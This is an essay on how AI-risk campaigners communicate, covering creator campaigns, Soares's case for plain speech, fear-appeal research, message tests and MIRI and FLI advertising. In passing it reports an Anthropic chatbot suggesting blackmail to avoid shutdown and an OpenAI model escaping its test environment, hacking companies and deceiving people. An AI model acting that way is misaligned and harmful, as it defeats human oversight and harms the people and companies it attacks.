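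Creators can also reach people who would never follow an AI researcher. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, trains experienced creators to cover AI and requires them to devote 60% of their output during the programme to AI's effects on society. One fellow, Janet Oganah, has an audience that is about 70% female and includes many people in East Africa and the African diaspora. She talks about AI mainly in connection with work. Her viewers may trust her because she already talks about their lives, but that also limits how much she can talk about human extinction without seeming like a different person.

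Competing for views can damage the credibility that makes a creator useful. Drew Spartz, whose channel *Species* covers AI risk, made a video about an experiment in which Anthropic's chatbot suggested that it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper. It then got 10 million views. Still, viewers who later read an account of the experiment centred on blackmail might feel cheated. A creator's own use of AI can also cause trouble. *Inside the Creator AI Reckoning* (Cobb, 2026) reports that many creators reconsidered how they use AI after Hank Green, the best-known face of *SciShow*, made headlines for his use of it.

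On 3 October 2026 a group of creators launched Team Human, which asks people to sign a call for "a global slowdown through international agreements". Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* says more than 60 well-known creators support it. The creators claim over 300 million subscribers in total, including 83 million for the engineer and inventor Mark Rober. Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this total is not a count of separate people or of signatures, since one person may follow several of the channels without agreeing with them about AI.

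The creators joined for different reasons. On the campaign's website, Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, the maker of *Joseph's Machines* refers to the attack on Hugging Face, Lindsay Nikole wants to protect the environment, and Jenny Hoyos wants to fight misinformation. The site lists extinction last among many problems. Having each creator raise a different concern probably makes the campaign more credible to their followers, because the concern suits the person they know, but fewer of them will hear the extinction claim.

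The same thing happened when the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) turned to musicians. Its songwriting contest about life with AI offered $25,000 in prizes, and the winner was a folk song about what people lose when machines make art. CAIS also invited actors and entertainment executives to a retreat in Los Angeles that October. Famous people may draw attention to the subject, as Prince Harry did for the superintelligence statement, but they will not necessarily convey the organisers' message.

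Creators rely on seeming independent, so it matters who pays them. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects on AI safety and planned to spend $100,000 a month. According to Diario TI, Team Human says nobody paid the creators to join, but it acknowledges that CAIS separately sponsors some videos about AI safety, which creators must label. CAIS also supports the campaign and will deliver the signatures to lawmakers. Viewers could reasonably wonder whether a creator who takes CAIS's money feels free to criticise a campaign it supports.

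Green's case shows why a sponsorship label may not be enough. Green, one of *SciShow*'s best-known presenters, made the sponsored episode with ControlAI, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he takes the various views seriously and personally leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". Even with a label, many viewers would probably have assumed that he agreed with the sponsor's main claim.

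Supporters of the AI industry also pay creators, often less openly. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* estimates that more than 80 influencers on X have probably taken money to promote articles that mostly favour the industry, some of them attacking "AI doomers". Most of the posts did not mention a sponsor. International Business Times' *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat* reports that some posts in a campaign by Build American AI, a group backed by technology investors, were labelled as advertising but did not make clear who had paid for them.

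Safety campaigners can criticise this only if they are more open themselves. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, already blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of the technology, and an undisclosed payment would give him a good example. Sponsored videos are easy to label, but fellowships and grants can influence what a creator covers for months without paying for any particular video, so the creator would have to disclose them on the channel itself.

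## Confidence, fear and hope in tone

Anyone who warns about AI, whether a company head or a YouTube creator, also has to decide how confident to sound, how much to frighten people and how much hope to offer them. A worried engineer can mention extinction apologetically at the end of a talk about software, or calmly tell a senator that it is the most likely way for both of them to die. Soares argues for confidence in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. Psychologists have studied the use of fear in warnings since the 1950s, though mostly for dangers that people can reduce themselves, such as smoking.

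### Speaking without embarrassment

Soares thinks that if a speaker seems ashamed of believing that AI will kill everyone, listeners will treat the belief as shameful, and that they are more likely to take the threat seriously if the speaker does. He thinks speakers have good reason to be confident, because Nobel laureates, heads of AI labs and the most cited researchers in the field say there is a real problem. He suggests asking dismissive listeners what they know that these people don't.

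Soares illustrates this with a dinner he attended with an elected official in late 2024. He encouraged the other guests to speak their minds, but the boldest concern they raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence could wipe humanity "completely off the map" and that this might start within three years.

One commenter objected that the story shows which beliefs politicians respond well to, not how to express them. The official also held the belief already, so the dinner did not test whether a confident manner persuades doubters. Another reader had found that talking about AI in an ashamed way rarely went well and made the speaker sound like a show-off rather than a worried person. Neither Soares nor his readers cite an experiment comparing the confident and ashamed manners.

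When some readers misunderstood him, Soares listed sentences he liked and disliked. The table shows four of them.

| Soares's example, shortened | His verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The race towards superintelligence is ridiculously risky", and humanity shouldn't be running it | Good | The speaker names the main fear |
| The risk is not tiny: it is "your most likely cause of death" | Good | The speaker says how likely the danger seems |
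| Everyone can agree "it'd be bad if AIs were used to enable terrorists to make bioweapons" | Bad, if the speaker is really worried about superintelligence | A safer subject replaces the real one |
| Even a very small chance is "worth focusing on, because the consequences are so huge" | Bad, if the speaker thinks the danger is substantial | The speaker hides how likely the danger seems |

A biologist whose greatest fear is bioweapons could use the third sentence without being cowardly. Soares objects to it only when speakers use it to avoid saying what they believe. He asks whether they have named the key issue and said how dire they think it is, so he is not advising anyone to cause as much alarm as possible.

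He isn't recommending rudeness. In a footnote, he suggests telling a senator what you believe, adding that the senator doesn't have to agree, and offering to work together where your interests overlap. He accepts that people who seem arrogant or overconfident can provoke a backlash. One commenter noticed that his good examples use "I", which leaves listeners free to disagree, whereas a phrase like "we can all agree" pressures them.

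### Why did California's bill fail?

Soares and a friend who helped draft SB 1047, California's vetoed AI bill, drew opposite lessons from its failure. Soares describes the bill as more or less requiring AI companies to file annual safety reports. During the drafting, he advised his friends to be much more explicit about the threat of extinction and the need for rules strong enough to prevent it. They wrote a milder bill, and the legislature weakened it further before passing it.

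The friend concluded from the veto that the bill had been slightly too controversial and might have become law if it had been a little weaker. Soares thought the bill had failed to get its message across. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put America behind China, and J.D. Vance, who said it would protect big technology companies from new competitors. Both men treated AI as an ordinary industry, which doesn't surprise Soares, because people who really expected everyone to die would hardly ask for annual reports. He believes that listeners notice such a mismatch between the danger and the request, and find it "fishy".

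The veto fits both explanations because both predict that this bill would fail. The friend's view also implies that a weaker bill would have had a better chance, but nobody put one before the governor, and nobody tried the explicit bill that Soares wanted. Governor Gavin Newsom gave another reason in his veto message, saying that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive AI models although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. Soares acknowledges that the episode did not help decide between his view and his friend's.

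The two may also have wanted different things from the bill. In a later comment, Soares recalled telling the drafters that an explicit bill would be less likely to pass but would do more good for the public conversation, though he warned that hindsight bias might have shaped this memory. If he remembers correctly, the friend could be right about the votes without Soares being wrong. One critic asked whose mind a stronger bill would have changed, since the AI companies and investors who lobbied against the actual bill would surely have opposed a stronger one too. Soares answered that he had wanted a differently designed bill aimed directly at extinction, which leaves open who would have voted for it.

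Other evidence about politicians is just as hard to interpret. On his podcast, Senator Cruz asked Musk how likely "killer robots" were to annihilate humanity. Cruz's dismissive tone discouraged some of Soares's friends, but Soares was pleased that the senator was thinking about the danger at all.

The praise for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is more useful evidence, because the book did state the risk bluntly and many prominent people responded well. But the friend pointed out that bluntness might have failed in 2023 even if it worked in 2025. Another critic thought Washington had become more receptive almost entirely because AI had become more capable. Soares replied that congressional staff had already received him well in the summer of 2023, and he credited blunt campaigners with some of the change since then.

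### Plain speech from people who are less sure

Soares originally advised people to share their concerns as if they were "obvious and sensible". A commenter, Buck, agreed that speakers shouldn't seem ashamed, but objected to treating a claim as obvious when the listener doubts it. He thinks listeners will wonder whether the speaker is an ideologue or takes them for idiots, and will find it harder to ask for reasons. He recommends stating the concern plainly while acknowledging which parts are hard to accept. For example, he presents the claim that AI is a huge deal as easier to believe than the claim that an AI might want to take what people have.

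Soares accepted this and reworded the essay. He explained that he had been thinking of people who get lost in disputes about whether the chance of disaster is 25% or over 90%. If an official asks them how bad things look, they sound vague and uncertain, even though they are quite sure that the companies are being reckless. Buck doubted that this happens often.

Plain speech does not require an extreme belief. One commenter who rejected the claim in the book's title still strongly agreed with Soares about shame, and suggested saying just as confidently that there is a real threat to humanity's existence and that society should do more about it. Another, writing from the 25% point of view, could not honestly say that AI development "is ridiculous and should stop", because a badly planned stop might make things worse. This commenter compared such a demand to that of Iranian leftists who called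 for an end to the Shah's regime without knowing what would replace it. Speakers can include these reservations and still make clear what they think, as in Soares's good examples.

Some readers worried about the modest-sounding argument, made by many campaigners, that even a tiny chance of extinction deserves attention because the loss would be so great. A commenter quoted Jeremy Gillen, who observes that people hear this kind of argument all the time, including from conspiracy theorists and sellers of get-rich-quick schemes. Gillen says people have no time to work out the odds, so they learn to ignore anyone who talks like this. The commenter had also found that many critics believe AI safety campaigners rely on this argument, and think worse of them for it.

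Soares agreed that the argument does a lot of damage and said that hardly anyone who has studied the subject thinks the chance is really small, but others named a well-known sceptic who puts it at about 1%. Someone who shares that estimate should say so. It is still a high chance of everyone dying, and stating it tells listeners more than asking them to imagine a chance too small to specify.

One commenter wanted campaigners to go further and denounce AI company employees as evil. This person argued that parents denounce anyone who threatens their children, so a campaigner who talks politely about the people endangering everyone's children will seem insincere. Another answered that people can do evil things without being evil, and that calling them evil makes it harder for them to change their minds gradually. It could also discourage employees from speaking out, and some of the most widely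 noticed warnings of 2026 came from AI company employees.

### What frightened people do

A biomedicine graduate who had followed the debate since 2023 told Soares that courage was not enough. In the graduate's experience, people will look at a short post about AI risk but lose heart once they realise they can't influence anything. A PauseAI volunteer replied with a list of things to do, and said they had started a local group and influenced a federal representative's office despite being "very bad" at organising. The graduate was grateful but thought that years of dire warnings and failed protests had left people depressed or cynical.

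Psychologists have long studied fear appeals, which are messages that describe a danger to change people's attitudes or behaviour. *Appeal to fear in health care* describes how Janis and Feshbach identified three defensive reactions to alarming messages in 1953. People avoid thinking about the subject, turn on the person who raised it, or push the message away by forgetting it or playing down the threat.

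Later researchers tried to explain why some frightened people act while others react defensively. In one influential account, people first judge how bad a threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it worries them, they ask whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it themselves. Psychologists call the answers efficacy. People who see an effective action they can take try to control the danger. People who see none can still control their fear, for instance by deciding that the speaker is a crank.

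*A meta-analysis of fear appeals* (Witte and Allen, 2000) combined earlier experiments and found support for this account. Frightening messages changed behaviour most when people also believed they could do something effective. Without that belief, equally frightening messages produced the most defensive reactions.

*Appealing to fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) is a larger review of 127 articles covering 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals shifted attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations. This means that a randomly chosen person who saw a fear appeal would respond more strongly than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The effect was larger when the message told people how to deal with the danger, presented it as both severe and likely to affect them, and asked for a one-time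 action.

Dolores Albarracín, one of the researchers, said in the University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015) that there were "no identifiable circumstances" in which fear appeals backfire. This is compatible with the defensive reactions that Witte and Allen found, because a message can work on average even if some people turn away from it. But psychologists still disagree about how to read the evidence. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* reports that some consider fear appeals effective only in very rare cases.

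There is also much less evidence about how fear affects what people do than about how it affects what they think. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions and made people more likely to look for information or pass it on. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated. Its participants saw a flipchart about tetanus with or without a frightening message, and the message made no difference to how many had the injection.

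### A danger that nobody can reduce alone

Fear appeals are most effective when they offer a simple personal remedy, which appeals about AI usually lack. Someone who is afraid of tetanus can get vaccinated, but no individual can protect themselves from superintelligence. Writing to a politician helps only if many other people also write, the politician acts, and other countries cooperate. The health studies are a reasonable guide to whether fear can change attitudes to AI, but a poor guide to whether it will make people act.

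Climate change is a closer comparison, because no individual can stop it either. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One was meant to arouse negative emotions. A control group read a literary passage. The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies and willingness to share climate information on social media. Finally, participants could complete up to eight pages of a tedious search for certain number combinations, and the researchers paid to plant a tree for each page completed.

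The negative-emotion exercise increased willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any of the other ten, but it appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. Negative emotions may therefore make people want to tell others about a problem but less willing to work on it.

There are two reasons to be careful with this result. First, the exercises that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest, so some participants may have run out of time or patience. The researchers still found some negative effects after adjusting for this. Second, writing a letter to someone in a future generation also seemed to reduce planting, as gloom did, although it raised support for climate policies more than anything else in the study.

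The finding about sharing probably applies to AI better than the one about trees, because sharing a post about superintelligence takes about as little effort as sharing one about the climate. But the post in the study gave a practical tip, that eating less meat and dairy could cut food-related emissions, and a post about extinction might not spread in the same way. The tree task rewarded individual effort immediately, whereas people who lobby for an AI treaty may wait years without knowing whether they have achieved anything. Gloom might discourage them more than it discouraged people doing the tree task, but the study cannot show that.

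Hope might help if it gave people a reason to think that joint action works. One of the 11 exercises, about effective collective action, strengthened belief in climate change even among people who initially doubted it. AI campaigners could cite the ozone layer, which individuals could not have saved alone. In 1987, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying it.

An AI campaigner who implies that one signature will save the world offers false hope, and people may feel cheated when nothing changes. A 1950s cartoon offered American schoolchildren similar comfort. In it, a turtle called Bert taught them to duck and cover their heads in a nuclear attack, which gave them something simple to do about a terrifying danger but would not have saved anyone close to the explosion.

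### Yudkowsky's article in *Time*

On 29 March 2023, a week after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, *Time* ran an article by Yudkowsky explaining why he had not signed it. He thought the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He predicted that if anyone built superhuman AI, everyone would die, a claim that later became the title of his book with Soares. He called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies, and said that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He also described the grief of seeing a daughter lose her first tooth and thinking she would never grow up.

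The article easily passes Soares's test, because it makes clear what Yudkowsky feared and how likely he thought it was. The threat it describes is as severe as possible and includes every reader, and Yudkowsky stated the remedy clearly. But only governments could carry out that remedy, he gave ordinary readers nothing to do, and he wrote that it would seem like a miracle if it happened. According to the account that Witte and Allen support, this combination should make many readers defensive.

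The hostile reaction to "bombing datacenters" that tlevin described in Washington looks like such a defence. But it could equally be a sincere objection to the policy, since someone can be willing to think about extinction and still be appalled by the idea of airstrikes. The same article might also make an ordinary reader feel helpless but prompt a senator to act, because a senator has far more power to bring about a treaty. A fair test would compare Yudkowsky's text with a version that kept the prediction and the grief but replaced the passage on airstrikes with a request to write to Congress.

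### MIRI's "Do Not Accept" advertisement

In November 2026 MIRI launched a campaign called "Do Not Accept", made with the agency Don't Panic. MIRI planned to show the campaign's film in cinemas and advertise outdoors in New York. Its chief executive said the public had "never agreed to the risks" of superintelligence and should be able to see what companies were signing them up for and refuse it.

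rcc (2026), in *rcc's Shortform*, welcomed the investment but doubted that the film would persuade people who are new to the subject. This LessWrong user complained that neither the film nor the campaign's website explains what superintelligence is, and thought many viewers would confuse it with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's new name for AI in general. The film tells viewers that superintelligence threatens everything they love, but not why. To hear the argument they have to visit the website, and rcc doubted that they would bother. After all, few people would look up a site called "Do Not Support Science" because an advertisement said that scientists were trying to kill them.

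Rcc was not against emotional appeals. They normally make people feel bad about something and then ask for help stopping it. This campaign makes people sad about human extinction, which almost everyone already thinks is bad, but asks them to oppose superintelligence. Viewers who don't see how superintelligence could lead to extinction have no reason to oppose it.

Research on fear appeals supports this criticism. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that messages had stronger effects when they presented the danger as likely to affect the audience, and people can't feel threatened by superintelligence if they don't know how it could harm them. One sentence might be enough, such as "Companies are trying to build machines more capable than people and do not know how to control them."

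Caleb Biddulph defended the film in the replies. He thinks many people respond better when the feeling comes first and the arguments later, and that AI safety already has plenty of material for people who enjoy arguments. He also thinks viewers can fill in some of the missing link, because many distrust AI companies and know from *The Terminator* that machines might turn on people. He finds the name "artificial superintelligence" fairly self-explanatory. Rcc replied that most people know AI from bad customer-service chatbots and jokes about its mistakes, and find it hard to connect that with a killer robot.

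Biddulph may well be right that emotion should come before explanation, since a viewer who feels nothing is unlikely to look for arguments. But this works only if enough people continue to the explanation, which the film leaves to the website. The film will probably work better on people who have already heard why AI might be dangerous and need only a reminder.

Seth Herd, another commenter, thinks such reminders are valuable in themselves. He argues that people in our culture show they care about an issue by advertising, so a lack of advertisements suggests that few people care. He would rather MIRI pushed ahead and adjusted its approach later. To adjust it, MIRI would need to find out what viewers had understood, perhaps by asking people leaving the cinema what superintelligence is, why it might kill them and what the film was meant to get them to do. It could then ask the same questions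 of people who had watched a version with one sentence of explanation.

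## Extinction or nearer harms as the message

MIRI's film asks cinema audiences to think about superintelligence. Some groups that share MIRI's fear would rather talk about jobs and children, which people already worry about. They may leave extinction out, hoping that rules against the nearer harms will also reduce the larger danger, or they may use the nearer harms to win people's attention and then move on to extinction. Critics mostly attack the first approach, while the most encouraging focus-group results come from the second.

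### The case for starting with jobs and children

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue in detail for messages about nearer harms. They accept that AI could cause human extinction and want governments to reduce that risk, so they disagree with MIRI mainly about how to achieve this. They argue that politicians will not stand up to a wealthy industry unless many voters rank AI among the most important problems. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach and Scala work, surveyed about 10,000 people in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

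By then the public had been hearing warnings about extinction for nearly three years. Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why no mass movement had followed.

People avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend their self-esteem and the beliefs they already hold, often by downplaying or rejecting the reminder. Trippenbach and colleagues therefore expect most people to notice a line such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and dismiss it. Their prediction is more pessimistic than the research on fear appeals, which found that frightening messages worked on average.

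People also underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year and 512-fold in three years. Scenarios in which AI speeds up its own improvement depend on this kind of growth, so they seem unrealistic to anyone who has no feel for it.

The last reason is that people engage more with information they can connect with their own lives. Any parent can imagine losing a child, but nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and most people know the idea only from films about killer robots.

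Trippenbach and colleagues admit that they took these ideas from research on other subjects and have no direct experiments on AI. They also discuss an awkward counterexample, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which showed Americans a nuclear war and influenced public opinion, although nobody had lived through such a war. They answer that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that millions still remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Their answer is reasonable, but it weakens their point about death. If a film about mass death could move people because they knew something similar had happened, the main obstacle for AI campaigners may be the lack of a real example.

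Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at Google searches. Searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when CAIS published its statement, but remained rare. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, after news reports about Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself after conversations with a chatbot. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose at the same time. They conclude that the deaths of children move the public in a way that warnings about extinction have not, but they warn that search figures are volatile and may not predict lasting support. People may also worry about extinction without searching for "AI extinction".

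### A test of eighteen messages

On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans took part in an online test of 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and respondents picked the most and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions and so saw each message about three times. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least, and about zero if they pick it equally often as either.

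| Theme | Overall result | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | Best average score | Strongest with people aged 65 and over |
| Children | Also high | The three messages scored most alike; women liked them more than men did |
| Weapons of mass destruction | Modest | Appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents |
| Inequality | Often picked as least compelling | Did better with people aged 25 to 34 |
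| Mental health | Often picked as least compelling | One unpopular message pulled the average down |
| Existential risk | Worst average score | Fourth of six with people aged 18 to 24 |

According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group. But in the detailed results, it came last or second to last in most groups and did slightly better with the youngest adults.

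The test's main limitation is that it only ranks messages against each other. Suppose 50 people in 1,000 would write to a politician after reading about jobs, and 45 would after reading about extinction. If nearly everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message would score badly even though it worked almost as well. It would also score badly if it persuaded nobody to write. To tell these cases apart, the researchers would have needed to show each message to a separate group, count the letters each group wrote, and compare the counts with those from a group that saw no message.

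The researchers made the messages similar in length, but three messages are a small sample of what could be said about a theme. One odd message on mental health, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," was unpopular, and without it the theme's average rose to about zero. A better sentence about extinction might likewise have raised the score for existential risk. Trippenbach and colleagues argue, however, that the theme matters more than the style, because messages about jobs and children did well however they were phrased.

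Participants in their focus groups cared a great deal about work but seldom saw it as a political matter, because many thought it was up to them to retrain. Jobs may therefore be the most compelling theme but not the one that produces the most letters. Participants discussing children, however, kept returning to particular tragedies, including Raine's death.

Another comparison suggests that people's concern about work goes beyond pay. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) reports a survey of US voters on statements by prominent people with strong opinions on AI. One of the two statements with the highest net agreement accused AI of working against "the working man, his liberty and his worth". That fits with the Seismic Foundation's focus groups, in which people often talked about respect and being replaceable. However, agreeing with a statement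 is even further from political action than finding it compelling.

### From present harms to a real incident

The consultancy Engagious ran focus groups on 28 and 29 July and 13 and 20 August 2026, with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. The groups used dial tests, which record reactions to each sentence of a script as well as to the whole. *UK Compass* reports on a survey of 2,774 British adults in which respondents rated five policy messages this way, from 0 to 100. The survey also showed a weakness of the method, because messages that offered hope but named nobody responsible and no concrete plan did well while people were listening but much worse once they thought them over.

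Engagious recommends a script in four stages:

1. present problems, such as jobs, data centres, privacy and harm to children;
2. an emerging problem, the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, hacked other companies and deceived people;
3. future problems, in which people use AI to cause a catastrophe or seize power, or AI itself threatens humanity;
4. particular rules that the government should adopt.

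The researchers had planned from the start to open with present problems and use the credibility they gained to talk about catastrophe. This was not enough in July, when the script relied on executives' warnings. The case for worrying about catastrophe became much more persuasive only with the attack on Hugging Face in August. Most participants had not heard of the attack, and many were horrified.

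An incident like this gives AI campaigners the real example they have lacked. It involves a named company and a sequence of events that anyone can follow, and listeners don't have to trust an executive's opinion about the future. The August script included an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and participants responded by mentioning *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *The Terminator* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Once people knew about a real incident, the films may have helped them imagine what could come next, although Trippenbach and colleagues worry that such films make the danger seem unreal.

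The attack is still limited evidence for the extinction claim. It shows that AI agents can break out of a test and attack other companies, but not that a more capable system would want to kill everyone or be able to. Some listeners may conclude only that OpenAI needs better security. Campaigners also can't produce an incident whenever they need one, and this one will shock fewer people as it becomes familiar.

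The focus groups also can't show how Americans in general would respond. Engagious does not say how many people took part or who paid for the research. The groups contained only liberals and conservatives, and people in a focus group can influence each other. The researchers don't report trying the stages in a different order, so the Hugging Face story might have worked just as well at the beginning. If so, the section on jobs and data centres would add nothing to the argument about catastrophe.

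### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Some people object to extinction messages because they fear that such messages will draw attention away from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public assesses risk, cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people, that tested this objection. All participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. One group read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about immediate risks or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite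 real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings, compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing many hypotheses.

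| What participants rated | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000 people) | June 2024 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not reported | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not reported | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not reported | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Seriousness of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | not reported | -0.42 | +0.11 |

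Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, but there was no consistent sign that they made people worry less about immediate harm. The best evidence that they distract people from immediate harm is the fall of 0.42 in May, but it narrowly missed statistical significance after the correction, and a larger experiment a month later found no such fall. In that experiment, participants in every group still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

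The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this research against the claim that talk of extinction distracts from nearer harms. The results support "not substitutes", but they give less support to "complements", because only the first experiment clearly showed that extinction headlines also increased concern about immediate harm. When the University of Zurich announced the results, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

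The experiments can't settle the whole dispute. *Nature*'s editors were worried about public debate and action on AI, and although readers can worry about several risks at once, a legislature has limited time for AI. A minister who spends the year on a summit about catastrophe may neglect biased hiring software even if voters care about both. The participants also read a few headlines once and answered immediately, whereas a campaign may run for months.

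### Four objections to changing the subject

In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, published on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares answers people who advise campaigners to hide their fear of superintelligence and talk instead about job losses, bioterrorism or the water that data centres use. He accepts that these other problems are real, and says that he and Yudkowsky claim no expertise in effective politics. But he has four objections to using these problems as a substitute.

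Soares thinks listeners can tell when someone is insincere. In his view, people who argue about a problem they consider secondary will make arguments that seem slightly off, and listeners will decide that they are confused or hiding something. Neither Trippenbach and colleagues nor Engagious reports asking whether people suspected a hidden motive, so their studies can't confirm or refute this. The objection doesn't apply to a parent or trade unionist who worries most about children or jobs. It is more serious for campaigners who follow the advice in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, because that paper openly recommends using everyday concerns to build support for rules that also prevent catastrophe, and any opponent can quote it.

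Campaigners who choose a nearer harm may also be tempted to exaggerate it. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, criticises the polling firm Blue Rose Research for testing a political advertisement that said AI was projected to eliminate 75% of American jobs within five years. ITIF says this figure has no credible basis. A false number about jobs can damage a campaign's credibility as much as an overconfident claim about extinction.

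He also objects that changing the subject is probably unnecessary, because politicians respond better to frank talk about superintelligence than to talk about deepfakes. He bases this on conversations with officials since mid-2023. Trippenbach and colleagues tested single messages on the public, so both sides could be right about their own audience. Officials can ask questions about a claim that a voter may see only as one sentence in a feed.

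Some evidence from outside politics also suggests that directness can work. At the Harvard event about the book, Kestin and Soares found that 60% of attendees who knew little about the subject raised their estimate of the risk and none lowered it. These people had chosen to come, and they heard a talk and a discussion, so they don't represent people who scroll past an advertisement. But together with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, the result is evidence against the idea that most people can't take in a message about extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues have a stronger case when they say that such messages have not yet produced mass action, because these results are ratings and estimates rather than actions.

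Soares also objects that the remedies differ. He grants some overlap, but doubts that the world will find an adequate response to superintelligence by accident while dealing with deepfakes. Engagious's results support both points. In July, participants supported six proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need the extinction claim to win support for them. But as the table shows, none of the six would prohibit companies from building superintelligence.

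| Rule that participants supported | How it might help against superintelligence | What it would still allow |
|---|---|---|
| The Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks | Testers may find a danger before release | Building the system in the first place |
| Companies report worrying incidents | The government gets earlier warnings | Continuing after a report |
| Companies must have a "kill switch" | People can turn off a system they still control | Building one that could get round the switch |
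| Stronger export controls on AI chips | Rival countries make slower progress | Development in the United States |
| States may pass safety laws if Congress does not | A state could adopt strict limits | Development in other states |
| Citizens have more say over data centres | Local opposition could delay some of them | Building elsewhere |

A message can therefore raise support for regulation without raising support for stopping superintelligence. Neither study reports asking whether people would support a halt. The nearest result comes from the Engagious groups, where some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if America did. Most of these men supported a binding international agreement, which is much closer than a reporting rule to what MIRI wants.

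Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger about chatbots and suicide will lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which could later help against catastrophic risks. Their model is environmental policy, in which separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one political cause. They call this an analogy, not a prediction, and accept that lawmakers might stop at age limits for chatbots, which would calm the public without giving governments any power over the most dangerous systems. Communicators would have to keep explaining how each nearer harm points to a need for broader rules.

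Finally, Soares thinks there may be too little time to lead people gradually from familiar issues to superintelligence. This is a strong objection to a plan that starts with child safety laws and waits years for broader ones, but it hardly applies to Engagious's script, which takes people from jobs to catastrophe in one session. That script doesn't replace the extinction message with nearer harms, because the extinction claim comes before any request. But Engagious reports no later survey of the participants, so we don't know whether their concern about catastrophe lasted after the session.

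### "Protect What's Human"

Four months after the Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its call for a prohibition on superintelligence, it was paying for an $8 million US advertising campaign that focused on near harms involving children and work. Combs describes two of the 60-second advertisements in *'Protect what's human'* (*The National*, February 2026).

In one, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates "that shaped us" and whether they will be able to think for themselves, and adds that machines cannot raise children. The other says that "our hands built America" and must build what comes next. It ends with "Protect what's human, regulate AI."

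These scripts fit the research well. Children and jobs were the two best themes in the test of 18 messages. The advertisement about work appeals to pride more than to wages, as the focus groups and the Institute for Family Studies' results suggest it should. Engagious later found that its participants were not much impressed by the claim that AI makes people dumber, because those who used it didn't think it had made them dumber. They worried much more about its effect on children's education and development, and FLI had applied a similar idea to children. They also responded better to the claim that AI is dehumanising, which is close to FLI's slogan.

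FLI's campaign also has an endorser whose experience fits its message. Megan Garcia sued Google and the chatbot company Character.ai after her son took his own life following long conversations with a chatbot. The companies later settled. She would be hard to accuse of changing the subject, because her focus is harm to children.

FLI's views are public in its statement on superintelligence, which Combs mentions in the same article. But someone who sees only the advertisements learns nothing about extinction and may not know who FLI is. FLI can reasonably answer that it also cares about children and work, and that an organisation need not mention all its concerns in one minute. Advertisements that leave out the danger behind FLI's call for a prohibition would still do poorly on Soares's test for plain speech.

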